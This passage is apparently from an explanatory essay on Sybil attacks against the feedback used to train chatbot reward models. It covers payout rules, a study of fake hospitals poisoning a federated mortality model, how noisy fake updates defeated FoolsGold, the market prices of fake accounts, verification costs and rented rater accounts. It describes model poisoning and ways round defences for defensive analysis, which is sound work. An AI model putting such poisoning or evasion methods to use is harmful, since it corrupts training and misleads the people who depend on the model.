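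Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also find the most generous payout rule that makes extra accounts pointless even when they're free. Under this rule, each account's payout halves whenever another account joins, so four people would together receive half of the reward, and ten people only about 2 per cent.

### Fake hospitals

A developer who can't prevent cheap accounts might hope to limit their influence with a median or some other robust rule. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested this on a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. They divided the records of 546,028 admissions among ten simulated hospitals. In each round, every hospital trained the shared model on its own records and sent the result to a server, which combined the ten versions. After several rounds, fake hospitals joined.

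The scores below are the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaging scored 0.87 without an attack.

| Attack | Averaging | Median | Similarity defence | Identity gate, then averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% fakes, all sending the same random numbers | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 33% fakes, trained on reversed labels | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
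| 50% fakes, trained on reversed labels | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The median did well until half the participants were fake, which is the breakdown point described earlier. The model then learned to predict survival where it should have predicted death.

The similarity defence, called FoolsGold, reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar. When the fakes all sent the same random numbers, the score held at 0.89 even when 60 per cent of participants were fake. Once each fake added its own noise, the fakes' updates looked less alike than those of the real hospitals, which were all learning from similar patients, so FoolsGold reduced the real hospitals' weight. With fakes at 33 per cent of participants, their share of the weight rose from a third to all of it within 16 rounds, and the score fell to 0.46.

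No single amount of noise beat every defence. With ten fake accounts and a little noise, the attack beat the median but not FoolsGold. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can choose the amount of noise to suit it.

With the identity gate, the server accepts updates only from participants who hold a credential issued by an authority, such as a hospital licensing board. It does not check the content of the updates. The gate rejected all 15,785 unauthorised submissions, and the score stayed where it would have been without an attack, even when 60 per cent of those trying to take part were fake. This is expected, since rejected submissions cannot affect the score. The method assumes that the authority makes no mistakes and takes no bribes.

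The gate didn't stop real hospitals from cheating. When the two largest reversed their own labels, the gate followed by averaging had a mean score of 0.41. Replacing the average with a median restored the score to 0.89, because two hospitals out of ten are a minority. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend using both the gate, to keep fakes from becoming the majority, and the median, to handle a dishonest minority among the real participants.

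This evidence comes from another kind of training, with only three to five runs per test. A hospital sends thousands of numbers in every round, whereas a rater may send only a few dozen comparisons in total, so a similarity check would have much less data to compare. The fakes also tried only to make the model worse. Planting one false claim in a reward model is a subtler goal and might be easier to hide.

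The gate recorded admissions on a blockchain, which most chatbots would not need. Tertulino and colleagues say that ordinary digital certificates are simpler and cheaper when one trusted operator runs the system. Deciding who would issue the certificates is harder for a chatbot developer, because raters have no licensing board.

### What a fake account sells for

Many sites use phone companies as a substitute for such an authority, by texting a code to each new user. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell a way around this check by receiving the code on a buyer's behalf. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked this market across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

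The table applies them to the earlier example. In that example, 1,000 honest raters favour A over B by 700 to 300, so an attacker needs 400 fake accounts to force a tie under equal weights. The last column uses Wagman and Conitzer's rule for individual voters and assumes that a win for B is worth $10,000 to the attacker. It shows the highest chance of winning that the rule can give A while leaving the attacker no reason to cheat.

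| Country of the phone number | Price per account | Price of 400 accounts | A's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,972 | 70% |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,296 | 63% |
| United States | $0.26 | $104 | 51% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $40 | 50.4% |
| Russia | $0.08 | $32 | 50.3% |

A rule that gave the attacker no reason to cheat would be hardly better than a coin toss at American prices, even with a clear majority of 400. An account would have to cost $12.50 for A to be certain of winning. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

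List prices understate the cost of a fake account because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If the buyer pays for every attempt, the first provider's accounts cost almost five times the list price. Much of the difference in success rates comes from the type of number, since platforms have learned to block cheap virtual ones.

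The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. But an attacker can usually buy accounts wherever they're cheapest. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and few readers would notice where it was registered. If a chatbot developer accepts phone numbers from every country, an attacker usually has to pay only the price in the cheapest one.

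OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that people no longer need to verify a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. OpenAI does require verification before someone creates a first API key, which lets software use its models, and *How many times can I use the same phone number* says that one number can serve for up to three verifications. OpenAI may have other ways of spotting fake accounts, but the price of a phone number doesn't set a minimum cost for an account used only to click thumbs-up.

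### What the checks cost honest raters

Any check strict enough to trouble an attacker also costs honest people something.

| Check | What an attacker needs for one more account | What honest raters give up | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Another fee | Money and a payment record | People who can't afford it or have no card |
| Phone number | A rented number | A number that links their accounts on different sites | People whose country or number the site rejects |
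| Identity document | Somebody else's verified account | Their legal name and a copy of the document | People without papers, or afraid to show them |
| Vouching | Members willing to lie | A record of whom they know | People who know no members |
| Proof of personhood | Another person willing to enrol | Often a scan of the face or eyes | People who can't reach a scanner or refuse to use one |
| Hired panel | A panel member's account | Personal details and work records | Everyone the company doesn't hire |

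A fee is the simplest of these, but honest raters would pay most of it. If each account in the example cost $10, the attacker would pay $4,000 for 400 accounts, and the 1,000 honest raters would pay $10,000 in total. A developer could reduce this burden by using feedback only from people who already pay for the chatbot, but the reward model would then learn nothing from free users.

Phone checks can exclude paying customers too. In *Paid ChatGPT Plus user blocked from Codex by mandatory phone verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complains that the check for Codex, a coding tool, doesn't offer their country code, +86 (China). They say this would force them to buy a foreign SIM card or use a third-party verification service, possibly from the same market that supplies fake accounts. In *Paid for ChatGPT Plus, but I'm blocked from using Codex*, another subscriber says OpenAI's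 fraud system rejected a genuine Vietnamese number. Two complaints aren't enough to establish how common this is.

Identity documents are harder to fake in bulk, but accounts that have passed a document check are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts in several grades, including "real-name verified".

Proof of personhood tries to give every human exactly one credential, ideally without recording a name. One approach scans people's irises and refuses anyone it has scanned before. Another has everyone attend a gathering at the same time so that nobody can be counted twice. This satisfies Douceur's condition that the tests happen simultaneously. Cryptography can then let people prove they hold a credential without revealing which one. These schemes could protect privacy better than a passport check, although people can't replace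 their irises if the scans leak. The schemes also can't prevent people from selling their credentials.

Making it harder to join also reduces the amount of feedback. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) notes that admission checks and invitation-only systems can slow adoption. A developer could avoid some of this loss by letting anyone rate but giving full weight only to verified accounts, though unverified people would then have less say.

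### Rented accounts and hired people

Hired panels also have a black market in accounts, though they look like the safest option because the company knows whom it pays. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people buying and selling European accounts on platforms that hire raters for AI companies, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a news summary, mentions at least 100 Facebook groups that offered such accounts, about 40 of which Facebook had removed. The platforms forbid the trade, and Scale AI, which owns Outlier, has restricted users from some countries to prevent fraud, which also shuts out honest workers there.

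Most buyers of these accounts probably want the wages rather than influence over a chatbot, but the trade means that the person doing the rating may not be the person who was verified. Strict enforcement may even encourage duplicate accounts. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an older report, some workers keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one for breaking the rules. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, also by AlgorithmWatch, an Outlier worker describes losing an account over an alleged breach, along with $20 to $30 in unpaid earnings.

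A platform can catch some rented accounts by asking for a new photo during work, but no identity check can detect that an account's real owner has been paid to give certain answers. An attacker also needs fewer bribed users than fake accounts. In the 700-to-300 example, bribing 200 of A's supporters narrows A's lead as much as adding 400 fake accounts, because each supporter who switches takes a vote from A and gives it to B.

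Bribery has a practical disadvantage for the attacker, who has to find 200 real people and trust them all to keep quiet. A developer can make bribery harder by choosing raters at random and keeping their names secret until they finish. A median or a cap then limits a bribed minority's influence, as it did with the two dishonest hospitals.

AI agents also weaken these checks. A network of 1,140 accounts on X used generative AI to hold automated conversations, according to the University of Cambridge. Agents that can operate a website could also submit ratings, and each could behave a little differently, which is how attackers defeated FoolsGold. In 2008, Wagman and Conitzer gave the effort of solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy only for humans, as an example of what an extra account might require. CAPTCHAs are a much weaker barrier when software can solve them, so the attacker's main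 expense becomes the phone number, document or person behind each account.

AI agents can also do the rating for honest people. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some workers already had AI models do their tasks. If thousands of verified people let the same model choose for them, every account would belong to a different person and pass every check, but most of the feedback the developer collected would come from that one model.
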